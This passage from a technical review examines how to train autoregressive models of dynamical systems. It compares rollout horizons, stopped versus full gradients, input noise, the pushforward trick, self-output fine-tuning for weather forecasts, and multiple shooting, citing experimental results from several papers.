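With enough computation, training can find good minima even on a rough loss surface. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues therefore expected the best horizon to lengthen with training time, and they tested this on the food web. They gave each network a fixed total training time and divided it equally among rollouts of one step, two steps and so on up to a maximum. The best maximum increased with the total time. This supports the prediction, though only for one system and for networks whose horizon was lengthened gradually.

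The roughness of the loss may not be the only cause. A ten-step rollout takes ten model evaluations in sequence, so a network trained on ten-step rollouts makes roughly a tenth as many updates in the same time. A tight time limit would therefore favour short horizons even if the loss were smooth.

Whatever the cause, this dependence means that tuning the horizon takes a lot of compute. The usual method is to compare settings in short trial runs and then train the best one for longer, but short trials will tend to select a horizon that is too short for the final run. For example, comparing twelve horizons at five learning rates requires 60 trials. The search would take as much compute as six full runs if trials with a tenth of the final budget ranked the combinations correctly, but as much as 60 if only trials with the full budget did.

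Tuning the learning rate and the horizon separately also saves little. In the food web experiment, the highest usable learning rate depended on the horizon and was lower for larger networks. A learning rate chosen for one-step training may therefore make a longer horizon look worse than it is.

Noise limits the horizon as well. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues repeated the food web experiments with increasing noise in the data and three sizes of network, and report that noise restricts the best horizon. We can estimate the limit for a chaotic system. If noise shifts the starting state by a fraction $\sigma$ of the system's range, the error grows roughly as $\sigma e^{\lambda t}$ and fills the range at

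$$t\approx\frac{\ln(1/\sigma)}{\lambda}.$$

Noise of 1% in the starting state grows to the size of the signal in about 4.6 Lyapunov times, and noise of 10% does so in about 2.3. Targets further ahead can barely be predicted from the starting state, so they mostly add noise to the gradient.

Within that limit, noise can be a reason to lengthen the horizon. Benechehab and colleagues showed that a noisy reading several steps ahead can determine a parameter more precisely than a reading one step ahead.

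### Weighted losses

Benechehab and colleagues trained one-step models on a weighted sum of the errors at several horizons. The models were for model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to improve its behaviour. When the agent had only a fixed set of recorded data, one-step training was a strong baseline in deterministic environments.

If the weight is multiplied by $\beta$ at each step, the weighted average distance ahead is $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, or five steps for $\beta=0.8$. But later errors may be larger, which offsets their smaller weights. If errors grow by 10% per step, squared errors grow by 21%, and with $\beta=0.8$ each weighted term is only about 3% smaller than the one before. The loss then depends heavily on steps far beyond the fifth. The same weights can therefore give a much longer effective horizon in an unstable system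 than in a stable one.

### Learned solvers for physical equations

Researchers also train autoregressive networks to replace numerical solvers for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space and time. *APEBench* (Koehler, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such networks. Its simplest example is a pattern that moves around a ring at constant speed. The model has only two weights, one for the current value at each grid point and one for the value at its right-hand neighbour.

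A standard numerical scheme has the same form as the model, so it is a natural comparison. The model trained on one step was more accurate than the scheme for the first 13 steps and less accurate after that. Training on 20-step rollouts raised the error at the first step by 11%, but that model was still more accurate than the scheme after 30 steps. Longer training horizons also moved the model's two weights closer to the scheme's. The distance between them was 0.034 with one-step training, 0.024 with ten steps and 0.010 with 50.

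Two weights cannot reproduce this motion exactly, so the model is misspecified and any fit is a compromise. The one-step loss is also convex here, so one-step training easily found its minimum. The longer horizon helped because the weights that minimize its loss are better.

For larger networks, the benefit depended on the architecture. In a two-dimensional version of the problem, rollout training clearly improved a convolutional network, which combines nearby grid points at each layer. It made little difference to a Fourier neural operator, which processes the whole grid at once.

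Koehler and colleagues also compared one-step training with five-step rollouts on three nonlinear equations. Rollout training generally reduced the error over 100 steps, most clearly for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. They suggest that rollout training helps with this equation because information can travel further across the grid during a rollout.

A third training method used a numerical solver to compute the correct next step from each state the network reached, much as the expert does in DAgger. This method gave the lowest long-range error on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, though not on the other two. At short range it was almost as accurate as one-step training. Some of the benefit of rollouts therefore seems to come from training on the network's own states, which does not require distant targets.

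### Rollouts of a walking robot

The Robotic World Model uses a recurrent network to predict the motion of a four-legged robot. In its standard form, the network receives 32 steps of true history and trains on eight-step rollouts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the reproduction in which teacher forcing did better only on one-step forecasts, evaluated forecasts of up to 368 steps, or about seven seconds of motion.

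On the four held-out trajectories, with three training runs per method, teacher forcing had 4.6 times the error of rollout training over 368 steps. Rollout training had the lower error on all four trajectories, but that is weak evidence that it is better. If the two methods were equally good, the same one would have the lower error on all four with probability $2\times(1/2)^4=1/8$. Extra training runs cannot make up for having so few trajectories, because they are tested on the same four, which come from only two recorded episodes.

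The paper therefore adds a larger test that holds out each of the ten recorded episodes once. Rollout training had lower error on all ten at 368 steps, and teacher forcing's error was 5.9 times as high. The same calculation now gives a probability of about 0.002. The models still share most of their training data, and all of it comes from about 200 seconds of one robot walking with one gait. The result is convincing for this dataset but is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be for another robot.

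The factor of 5.9 compares a useful forecast with one that is worse than always predicting the average state, so it depends mostly on how far the teacher-forced model drifted. On the two episodes held out in the first test, predicting the average gave a normalised error of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for rollout training and 3.8 for teacher forcing.

At one step, teacher forcing did very slightly better when the test used many short windows. It was ahead on only six of the ten episodes, which could easily be chance.

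The reproduction also tested two training horizons longer than eight steps. After a short training run, both had lower error than the eight-step model. With more training, the eight-step model had lower error than each of them on at least one measure. In the food web, by contrast, more training time favoured longer horizons. Four trajectories are too few to show which horizon is best, but the ranking changed with the training budget in both cases.

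Rollout training did not make every network useful. A multilayer perceptron and a transformer, both trained on rollouts with the same settings, had errors of 1.4 and 2.0 at 368 steps, both worse than predicting the average.

### Rollout accuracy and planning success

That reproduction did not train a control policy, so it does not show whether the better forecasts would have made the robot walk better. Many learned models are used to help choose actions. A planner uses the model to predict how well each of many possible plans would do, then carries out the one with the best prediction. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing prediction error is the wrong goal for models used this way.

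Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of a plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost, and let $g$ be the largest difference between the two over all the plans considered. If the planner chooses $\hat u$ and the best plan is $u^*$, then

$$D(\hat u)\le\hat D(\hat u)+g\le\hat D(u^*)+g\le D(u^*)+2g .$$

The middle step holds because the planner chose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan's cost is therefore at most $2g$ higher than the best plan's.

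Suppose two plans have true costs of 1 and 5, and the model predicts 1.2 and 0.9. The planner picks the second plan, whose true cost is 4 higher. If the model had overestimated the second plan's cost by 4.1 instead of underestimating it by 4.1, the planner would have made the right choice. Tests on recorded data may miss this kind of error, because a planner also evaluates actions that are missing from the data.

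You et al. prove that a model can be perfect on the states in its data and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. This shows that low error on recorded data does not guarantee good plans. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that rollout training leaves planning success unchanged because it improves accuracy only near the data. A network uses the same parameters for familiar and unfamiliar states, so training that reduces error on the data can also change predictions elsewhere. Their more detailed bound assumes that the learned dynamics are linear and that the model's error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the data.

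Their own experiments do not clearly support the stronger claim either. They trained models with a one-step loss and with a rollout loss, both on six-step stretches of data, and tested them on a navigation task (TwoRoom) and an object-pushing task (PushT). The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for three training runs.

| | One-step loss | Mean | Rollout loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
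| TwoRoom | 90, 86, 88 | 88.0 | 86, 90, 90 | 88.7 |
| PushT | 84, 78, 92 | 84.7 | 92, 90, 92 | 91.3 |

The methods were about equal on TwoRoom, but rollout training was almost seven points better on PushT. About half of that difference comes from one weak run with 78% success. Three runs are too few to establish an improvement, but the results don't show that success is unchanged either. You et al. call for a larger replication.

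There is stronger evidence that validation loss is a poor way to choose a model for planning. Across all the runs, its rank correlation with success was only 0.02. Within one run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the one from an epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time. Rollout accuracy does seem to matter for planning when it is measured on the states that the planner reaches, where its rank correlation with success was 0.62.

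*Beyond Myopic World Models*, in contrast, recommends optimising the long-range prediction directly. Its model receives a starting observation and a sequence of actions, and predicts only the final observation. On simulated robots, a model trained on distances of up to 50 steps deteriorated sharply beyond 50, while one trained on up to 100 steps remained stable to 200. Raising the maximum to 400 made very short forecasts worse and helped little with familiar action patterns, but it reduced the error on unfamiliar ones.

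The paper also retrained an existing recurrent model on up to 100 steps instead of three, to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the architecture. The table gives the errors for a simulated humanoid.

| Evaluation horizon | Recurrent, up to 3 steps | Recurrent, up to 100 steps | Direct, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
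| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The longer training horizon cut the recurrent model's error at 100 steps by 61% but multiplied its one-step error by 2.5. The horizon affected long-range error much more than the architecture did. Training on 100 steps evidently worked even for a recurrent model, possibly because each example used a random number of steps up to the maximum, so many examples were short.

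The paper did not test planning, so it cannot refute the argument of You and colleagues. It did, however, test the humanoid models on less familiar actions, where a planner needs the benefit of a longer training horizon. The training data came mostly from an expert controller, with short bursts of random actions, whereas this test used entirely random actions. The longer horizon still reduced the recurrent model's 100-step error, but by only 21%, much less than on actions like those in the training data.

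Recent work on planning still uses rollout training. *SkipWorld* (2026), a visual navigation system, trains its model on the model's own predictions so that training resembles planning. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests models on goals that differ from those in the training data, and measures rollout error and planning success separately. It notes that a generative model can have a low average error and still miss a small change that decides whether the task succeeds.

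### What sets the best horizon

In theory, the Lyapunov time is a natural unit for the training horizon, but these experiments do not show that it determines the best horizon, because none of them varies the Lyapunov exponent while keeping the rest of the system, the network and the training budget fixed.

The gradient measurements for the Lorenz system also cover very little time. In the first version of their paper, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues plotted them for horizons of up to 0.025 time units, although the system's Lyapunov time is about 1.1. Over 0.025 units, chaos widens a small gap between trajectories by only about 2% on average, but the gradients grew far more than that. Much of the growth may come from accumulation over the steps. Even with a Jacobian of 1, both the error and its sensitivity to the parameters grow in proportion to the number of steps, which makes the gradient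 of a five-step loss 11 times as large as that of a one-step loss.

With steps of 0.005 units, a rollout needs about 220 steps to cover one Lyapunov time. The compute needed for such rollouts, or the errors that accumulate during them, may therefore limit the horizon well before chaos does.

Model error limits the usable horizon much as noise does. In a chaotic system, each tenfold reduction in model error extends the horizon by 2.3 Lyapunov times. Greater capacity or longer training can reduce model error, but this extends the horizon only until noise becomes the larger source of error. In the food web, larger networks were more accurate when there was little noise, but all three sizes did about equally well when there was a lot.

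A more accurate model also benefits less from a long training horizon, and an exact model trained on perfect data needs only one step. A larger network makes longer rollouts easier to train on but may reduce their benefit, so its best horizon could be longer or shorter than a small network's.

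## Training on the model's own outputs without long gradients

A rollout loss does two things. It gives the model its own imperfect predictions as inputs, so the model trains on the kind of state it will meet in use. It also sends gradients back through every step, so training can change an early prediction to improve a later one. Only the long gradients contain the products of Jacobians that explode in chaotic systems. If most of the benefit comes from the inputs, stopping the gradients should keep that benefit and avoid the explosion.

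### Separating the inputs from the gradients

List, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the same networks in three ways: on single steps, on rollouts with stopped gradients, and on rollouts with full gradients. Their paper, *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, appeared in *Computer Methods in Applied Mechanics and Engineering*, according to the group's code repository, tum-pbs.

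The main comparison covers more than 400 networks, each of which corrects the state after a fast but crude numerical solver has advanced it by one step. Stopped gradients are more practical here because a full gradient has to pass through the solver, and most existing solvers can't supply derivatives.

The three systems were the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation, which is chaotic and has one space dimension; the wake behind a cylinder; and a two-dimensional turbulent flow. Their longest training horizons were 3, 16 and 4 steps, respectively. The table gives the forecast error for some of the network sizes, as a percentage of the error after one-step training.

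| System and number of parameters | Stopped gradients | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| KS, 500 | 70 | 34 |
| KS, 33,000 | 94 | 62 |
| KS, 1 million | 151 | 102 |
| Wake, 6,300 | 54 | 33 |
| Wake, 1 million | 69 | 62 |
| Turbulence, 32,000 | 100 | 89 |
| Turbulence, 1 million | 82 | 78 |

List and colleagues report an average improvement over one-step training of 33% with stopped gradients and 92% with full gradients. Averaging the error ratios over all thirteen combinations of system and network size gives a fall in error of 16% with stopped gradients and 37% with full gradients. The 92% can't be an average fall in error, because that would leave 8% of the one-step error. Only one combination came close to that, and there a few bad runs seem to have inflated the one-step average. Elsewhere they put the extra gain from long gradients at 15%, which doesn't fit the results either.

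Training on the model's own states helps even without long gradients, but it accounts for less than half of the total benefit in these figures. The largest KS networks gained nothing from these rollouts. List and colleagues suggest that a large network is already so accurate that its own states resemble the true ones, while the stopped gradient is still just as crude an approximation.

A later rerun casts some doubt on that explanation. The group, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), trained two sizes of KS network for four times as long, with a different learning-rate schedule. With stopped gradients, the error was 46% and 29% of the one-step error, compared with 109% and 80% in the original runs of the same two networks. With full gradients, it was 8% and 12%, compared with 80% and 64%. All the networks became more accurate with longer training, yet the benefit of rollouts grew.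 The food web experiment in the previous section also favoured longer horizons when there was more time to train.

Each update takes longer with rollouts. One-step training of the largest KS graph network took 34 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for rollouts with stopped gradients and 87 for rollouts with full gradients. For a turbulence network, the times were 3.6, 10 and 16 hours, respectively. The time saved by one-step training could be used to train several networks and keep the best. For some network sizes, the best of 8 or 20 one-step networks matched the rollout-trained ones, but in many cases it was no better than the average network trained with full gradients.

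### Why a larger batch does not help

Training with three-step rollouts uses three predictions per starting state in the loss, so it might outperform one-step training simply because it uses more data per update. List and colleagues tested this by tripling the batch size of one-step training on the KS equation, and the one-step networks did not improve.

The extra examples in a larger batch are still pairs of true states, so they can make the one-step fit more precise but can't show what the network does after a mistake. In the earlier example, the model's one-step error is 0.01 on true states and grows by 0.15 times any error already present. More true states would help to estimate the 0.01, but the 0.15 doesn't affect the one-step loss at any batch size.

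### What a stopped gradient leaves out

A prediction's sensitivity to a parameter follows the earlier recursion, $s_{k+1}=J_k\,s_k+p_k$. Stopping the gradient removes the Jacobian term $J_k\,s_k$ and leaves only the direct effect $p_k$.

How much sensitivity a stopped gradient loses depends on the system. Suppose the Jacobian is constant and every direct effect is 1. At step fifty, a stopped gradient keeps half of the sensitivity if the Jacobian is 0.5, about a tenth if it is 0.9, and less than a thousandth if it is 1.1.

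List and colleagues make the same point by counting terms. The full gradient of a $K$-step rollout has $K(K+1)/2$ terms, one for each pair of a scored step and an earlier or equal step that influenced it. A stopped gradient keeps only $K$ of them, which is 3 out of 6 for three steps but 20 out of 210 for twenty. They conclude that the number of missing terms grows as $K^2$ while the number kept grows as $K$. The count treats all terms as equal in size, but the missing terms are mostly small in a strongly stable system and tend to be the largest in a chaotic one.

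A gradient that is too small does little harm if its direction is still right. In the earlier example of a process observed with measurement noise, training on five-step rollouts with stopped gradients settles at $\theta=0.82$ instead of 0.84, because the later steps count for less. The mean error is 0.650, compared with 0.649 for the full rollout loss and 0.685 for one-step training, so stopping the gradients keeps almost all of the benefit of rollout training.

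With more than one parameter, the stopped gradient can lose the information entirely. Suppose that at each step a model moves an object by its velocity and then multiplies the velocity by $\theta$, and that the loss scores only the position. Within a single step, $\theta$ doesn't affect the position, so the stopped gradient is zero at every step and the model never learns $\theta$. The full gradient includes the effect of $\theta$ on the position, which starts at step two. The yeast model in the previous section, with its unmeasured chemical, has a similar structure.

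List and colleagues also varied the training horizon, each time starting from a KS network already trained on single steps. One Lyapunov time is about twelve steps here. The table gives the mean error of the finished networks.

| Training horizon | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped gradients | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 3.3 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
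| Full gradients | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 3.5 |

The spread between runs was around 0.06, so the differences among short horizons with stopped gradients mean little. Training with stopped gradients clearly failed beyond ten steps, while training with full gradients kept improving the networks past the Lyapunov time, up to 16 steps, before it failed too. The earlier failure is surprising if exploding gradients are the main danger, because the stopped gradient contains no long product of Jacobians. List and colleagues attribute it to the growing mismatch between the loss and the updates.

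### Networks without a solver

When List and colleagues removed the solver and had the network predict the next state on its own, long gradients became less important. They report that training with stopped gradients improved accuracy by 41% and that full gradients improved it by a further 30%. The ranking of the methods depended on network size.

| Error of pure predictors | One-step | Stopped gradients | Full gradients |
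|---|---|---|---|
| KS graph network, 33,000 parameters | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| KS graph network, 1 million | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Wake, 67,000 | 0.073 | 0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| Wake, 1 million | 0.00027 | 0.00033 | 0.00010 |

Smaller networks often did slightly better with stopped gradients, but the largest did clearly better with full gradients. The table omits the smallest KS predictors because their errors were mostly above 1, where the forecast no longer resembles the truth and the ranking hardly matters. In the wake flow, the smallest network's errors averaged hundreds of millions after one-step training, while both kinds of rollout training kept it stable.

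Including a solver improved accuracy more than training with full gradients did. Networks that corrected a solver and trained with stopped gradients were on average 13 times as accurate as networks of the same size that trained with full gradients but had no solver. So there is good reason to connect a network to an old simulator even if the simulator can't supply derivatives.

### Noise on the inputs

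The way to imitate a model's own errors with the least compute is to add random noise to the true input and keep the true next state as the target. This needs no rollout, and each update takes the same compute as in one-step training.

A linear model shows what the noise does. If an input has variance $v$, its true coefficient is $a$, and the added noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then least squares gives

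$$\theta=a\,\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A coefficient of 0.9 along the first direction becomes 0.898, while a coefficient of 1.1 along the second becomes 0.04. Errors along the second direction, where true states hardly vary, therefore die out in a rollout instead of growing by 10% per step.

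The suppression is also a mistake if the real system amplifies small deviations in the second direction, because the model no longer reproduces that amplification. Stronger noise makes the model less accurate in the well-sampled direction too, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.72.

Random noise also has a different structure from a network's errors, which tend to be smooth and to recur in the same places. List and colleagues point out that adding noise doesn't necessarily bring the inputs closer to the states the model will reach. In *Accelerating high-order energy-stable discontinuous Galerkin solver using auto-differentiation and neural networks*, Wang, Marino and Ferrer (2025) conclude from earlier work on flow simulation that noise improves accuracy but doesn't stop errors from accumulating, and may degrade the model. They train through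 a differentiable solver instead.

Adding noise remains common because it is simple. *RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in models that generate an image piece by piece, where each piece is a vector of 768 numbers instead of the usual 16 or 32. Rescaling these vectors made the training loss fall faster but did not ensure better images, a problem the paper attributes to exposure bias. It therefore adds Gaussian noise to the pieces that the model sees during training, and reports that rescaling and noise together bring the results close to those with the shorter vectors.

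### The pushforward trick

The pushforward trick replaces artificial noise with the model's own error. Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, introduced it for networks that solve partial differential equations. As *Autoregressive Renaissance in Neural PDE Solvers* (2023) explains, the model runs for two steps and the gradient passes only through the second:

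1. Start from a true state and predict the next one.
2. Treat that prediction as fixed data.
3. Predict one more step from it.
4. Compare the result with the true state two steps after the start, and update the model.

This method scores only the last step, unlike the stopped-gradient rollouts above. It can run more than one unscored step first. *BubbleML* (2023), a benchmark built on simulations of boiling, does not fix the number of unscored steps, and adds Gaussian noise to the input when there are none.

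On the doubling series 1, 2, 4, a model with $\theta=1.5$ predicts 1.5 and then 2.25, where the true values are 2 and 4. The full derivative of the second prediction with respect to $\theta$ is $2\theta=3$, but the pushforward trick uses 1.5 because it treats the first prediction as a constant. Both gradients raise $\theta$ towards 2, and training with either one reaches 2 if the updates are small.

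But with the first prediction fixed at 1.5, the best $\theta$ is 2.67, which turns 1.5 into 4. If training reached 2.67 before making a new first prediction, the new prediction would be 2.67 and the best $\theta$ would be 1.5 again, so $\theta$ would alternate between the two values forever. The trick therefore depends on refreshing the predictions as the model changes.

List and colleagues tried a version of it on six-step rollouts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation. Leaving the first step out of the loss and the gradient gave a mild improvement over using the full chain from the start of training. Cutting the gradient into two or three shorter pieces gave no improvement. Training the network on single steps first and then using full gradients worked better than any of these shortcuts.

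### Stored predictions

A model can also train on states far along a rollout without repeating the rollout for every update. Data as Demonstrator, which Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell proposed in 2015, does this in rounds. It trains a one-step model, rolls it out along the recorded trajectories, and pairs each predicted state with the true state at the next time step. It then adds these pairs to the original data and retrains on the whole set. The procedure resembles DAgger, but uses recorded data in place of the expert.

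A replay buffer does the same thing continuously. It holds states, each labelled with its time. At each update, the model takes a state from the buffer, predicts one step ahead, and trains on the error against the true state at that time. The prediction then goes into the buffer, so a later update may start from it and predict one step further. New true states replace some of the old entries. The buffer can therefore contain states from many steps into a rollout, even though each update backpropagates through only one step.

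Stored states become outdated because earlier versions of the model produced them. After a large update, the model may no longer make the errors that the buffer contains. A small buffer or slow learning limits the problem.

### Self-output fine-tuning for weather forecasts

*Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (Cai and Lin, 2026) compares several of these methods on regional weather forecasts and proposes an even simpler one. It adapts Aurora, a large pretrained weather model from Microsoft, to regions of about 35 by 45 degrees. Each step covers one hour, so a seven-day forecast requires running the model 168 times.

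Cai and Lin first asked how much of the error in a long forecast comes from feeding the model's predictions back into it. They compared this rollout with direct prediction, in which the model forecasts the full lead time in one pass. The error grew much more slowly with direct prediction, both for temperature near the ground and for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. They conclude that propagated errors are a main cause of poor long forecasts.

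Missing information probably also contributes to the gap. The model receives nothing about the weather outside the region around Taiwan, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries air about 6,000 kilometres in seven days, which is further than the region is wide. Missing information can favour direct prediction, as it does for linear models, even when nothing is wrong with the training states.

They next tested whether predicted states differ from real ones. A small classifier, working on Aurora's internal representation of each state, distinguished real states from one-step predictions with almost 100% accuracy, although the maps looked the same to the eye. This shows that the inputs change from the first step, but not that the change does harm, since the classifier may rely on a faint blur that hardly affects the next forecast. The Fréchet distance between the two sets of representations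 was tiny after six hours (0.007) and large after seven days (1.1).

Self-output fine-tuning (SOFT) addresses this first change:

1. Train a model on single steps until it is accurate.
2. Freeze a copy of it.
3. Use the frozen copy to predict one step from a true state.
4. Train the other copy to predict the following true state from that prediction.

This method is the pushforward trick with a frozen model for the first step. Cai and Lin did not compare it with the pushforward trick, so the effect of freezing is unknown. Each method started from the same one-step model and trained for 50 more epochs. The table gives the mean absolute error in near-surface temperature after seven days, in degrees.

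| | Taiwan | Europe | "North America" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 3.03 | 5.25 | 5.30 |
| Two-step rollout | 2.90 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.69 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| Replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| SOFT | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.66 |

The coordinates listed for North America lie in north-east Asia and the neighbouring Pacific, so either the label or the coordinates are wrong.

SOFT had lower error than the two-step rollout for all four main variables in all three regions. The comparison with the replay buffer was much closer. SOFT had lower error on all four variables around Taiwan and on three of the four in the third region, but the replay buffer had lower error on all four in Europe. Gaussian noise did surprisingly well, with lower error than the two-step rollout in seven of the twelve combinations of variable and region, though in Europe its forecast of temperature at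 850 hPa was worse than that of one-step training.

These results may not contradict those of List and colleagues, who found full gradients better than stopped ones. Half of the two-step rollout's loss is on predictions from true states, while SOFT trains only on predictions from predicted states. The rollout also covers only two hours, which is very short for a seven-day forecast, and Cai and Lin did not test a longer one. They report one figure for each method and no spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

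They also applied SOFT to models already trained with the other methods. It lowered the temperature error of the rollout-trained model by 4%, to 2.79 degrees, which is still worse than SOFT applied directly to the one-step model. With a second architecture, which they trained from scratch, SOFT reduced the error in temperature at 850 hPa by 59%. But that model's forecasts failed both before and after SOFT, with near-surface temperature errors of 29 and 28 degrees.

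Cai and Lin support the method with a theorem for linear models, which bounds the loss of a $k$-step rollout by twice the SOFT loss plus two other terms. Their proof compares the $k$-step forecast with the true state two steps ahead, so the result is meaningful only for $k=2$. For $k=2$, one of the other terms is zero, and the second grows with the difference between the fine-tuned model and the frozen one.

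That remaining term reflects a limitation of SOFT. The fine-tuned model learns to correct the frozen model's errors, but in use it has to continue from its own. In the doubling example, fine-tuning a frozen model with $\theta=1.9$ gives $\theta=4/1.9\approx2.11$. The two-step forecast becomes 4.43, further from the true value of 4 than the original 3.61. A large network may not overcorrect like this, because it can respond differently to true and predicted states, as the classifier's success suggests. The example still shows why Cai and Lin insist on starting from an accurate one-step model.

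### When the true next state is a poor target

All these methods, from noise to SOFT, train the model to predict the true next state from an imperfect one, because recorded data contain no equivalent of DAgger's expert.

In the chaotic system that doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part, suppose the true state is 0.30 but the model has drifted to 0.35. The correct successor of 0.35 is 0.70, but the recorded target is 0.60, the successor of 0.30. The model therefore has to learn a correction for its drift along with the dynamics. If it usually drifts up by 0.05 at that point, the correction is useful because it cancels a predictable error. If it is equally likely to drift up or down, no single correction is right in every case, and minimising squared error moves the prediction towards an average of the possible targets. In the linear formula above, this averaging makes the coefficient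 too small.

The damage depends on how far the state has drifted. For a model that adds an error of 0.0001 at each step of this system, the recorded target is wrong by 0.0002 after one step and by about 0.2 after ten. The pushforward trick and SOFT therefore have nearly correct targets when the one-step model is good. A replay buffer with old states, or a long rollout with stopped gradients, may have targets almost unrelated to the inputs. This could also partly explain why the stopped-gradient networks failed at around one Lyapunov time.

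Training with full gradients uses the same imperfect targets, but it can also reduce the error by changing the earlier steps so that the state drifts less. With stopped gradients, each update can only train the model to correct a state that has already drifted.

It is unclear how much forecasts would improve with better targets. When Koehler and colleagues used a solver to supply the targets, they got the best long-range forecasts for only one of three equations.

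Video generation can avoid the problem, since a generated clip has no single correct continuation. Self Forcing, a 2025 training method, has the model generate a whole clip during training, basing each new frame on frames it has already generated. The model produces each frame by removing noise in several passes. To save memory, Self Forcing sends the gradient through only one of these passes per frame and doesn't carry it back into earlier frames.

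The loss then applies to the whole clip. It compares the distribution of generated clips with that of real video, usually as represented by a pretrained model, rather than comparing each frame with a recorded one. It doesn't penalize a clip for drifting away from any particular recording as long as the clip still looks like real video, but it does penalize fading colours or frozen motion. This loss is not enough for weather forecasting, because a realistic storm in the wrong place is still an error.

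## Restarting, lengthening or replacing the rollout

Stopping the gradient at every step prevents training from accounting for how early predictions affect later ones, but in a chaotic system the full gradient of a long rollout explodes. One compromise keeps the full gradient but restarts the rollout from data every few steps.

### Multiple shooting

Engineers have used this idea since the early 1980s under the name multiple shooting. They split a long series into segments, run the model separately over each one, and add up the errors. In the simplest version, every segment starts from a recorded state. The loss is then the rollout loss with $K$ equal to the segment length, except that the starting points are $K$ steps apart instead of one step apart.

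Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the smoothness of this loss depends on the length of the longest segment, not the length of the series. If one step multiplies distances by at most 1.1, their upper bound on the loss's slope grows by a factor of about $4\times10^{16}$ over one 200-step run, but by a factor of only 2.6 over five-step segments. *Deep Subspace Encoders for Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) makes a similar argument for any loss whose rollouts stop after a fixed number of steps.

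Restarting from recorded states also passes their measurement errors to the model. In the doubling series with a bad first reading (1.5, 2, 4, 8), the three-step fit was 1.73 because its only rollout started from 1.5. If we instead fit the starting value together with $\theta$, and score it against the first reading like any other prediction, the best fit starts from 1.13 and has $\theta\approx1.92$, much closer to the true value of 2.

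The full version of multiple shooting treats the starting state of every segment as an unknown to be fitted. *Multiple shooting for training neural differential equations on time series* (2021) gives two advantages: the data supply good first guesses for these states, and the segments can run in parallel. Early in training, when the network can do little more than a linear model, the optimiser can also improve the fit by moving the starting states. The disadvantage is an added constraint at every boundary, because each segment must end where the next one begins.

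Researchers enforce these constraints in different ways. *A condensing approach to multiple shooting neural ordinary differential equation* (2025) requires the gaps to be zero. *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery* (2022) describes a version that adds the mean squared gap, weighted by $\beta$, to the loss. *Latent Neural ODEs with Sparse Bayesian Multiple Shooting* (Iakovlev, Yildiz and colleagues, 2022) controls the gaps with a probability distribution.

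If the gaps close completely, the segments join into one continuous run. The best parameters are then the same as for a single long run with a fitted starting state, but they are easier to find. If gaps remain, they can hide a fault in the model. For example, a model whose state decays too fast can still fit the data well if each new segment starts from a higher state. However, *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) allows gaps because they make the fit more robust to numerical errors and to a model that doesn't match the system exactly.

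### Truncated backpropagation through time

Truncated backpropagation through time splits the rollout into segments. The model carries its own state from each segment into the next, so the forward run continues, but gradients go back no further than a fixed number of steps.

The resulting gradient is biased because it leaves out older effects. In the earlier example with a constant Jacobian, a gradient that reaches back ten steps keeps 99.9% of the sensitivity at step fifty if the Jacobian is 0.5, 65% if it is 0.9, and 1.4% if it is 1.1. A gradient stopped at every step keeps much less, but the ten-step gradient still loses nearly all of the sensitivity in the unstable case, where the Jacobian is 1.1.

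In a chaotic system the forward run is also a problem, because after a few Lyapunov times the carried state bears little relation to the targets. Mikhaeil and colleagues compared ways of starting each window, with the window length fixed at its best value. Starting from zero or from the carried state gave very poor results, while starting from a state inferred from the data worked well. How each window is started therefore matters at least as much as shortening the gradient.

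### Sparse teacher forcing

Sparse teacher forcing, the method that worked well in that comparison, lets the network run freely for $\tau$ steps and then replaces its state with one inferred from the data. For a recurrent network with a linear output layer, least squares gives the internal state that best fits the current observation. Training measures the error before each replacement, as in ordinary teacher forcing.

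Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest setting the interval to the predictability time,

$$\tau=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The interval between forcings in sparse forcing is the time in which a small gap between trajectories doubles, or about 0.69 Lyapunov times. In the chaotic doubling system, this is exactly one step, so sparse forcing becomes ordinary teacher forcing. For a brain recording with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.017 per step, it is 41 steps.

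To test the rule, they varied $\tau$ for three types of recurrent network on the Lorenz system and on the Duffing oscillator, which a periodic force drives into chaos. They let the trained networks run freely for a long time, then compared the results with the data on how often the system visits each region of its state space and on its power spectrum, which shows how the motion is divided among frequencies. These measures suit chaotic systems because even a very good model soon diverges from the exact trajectory.

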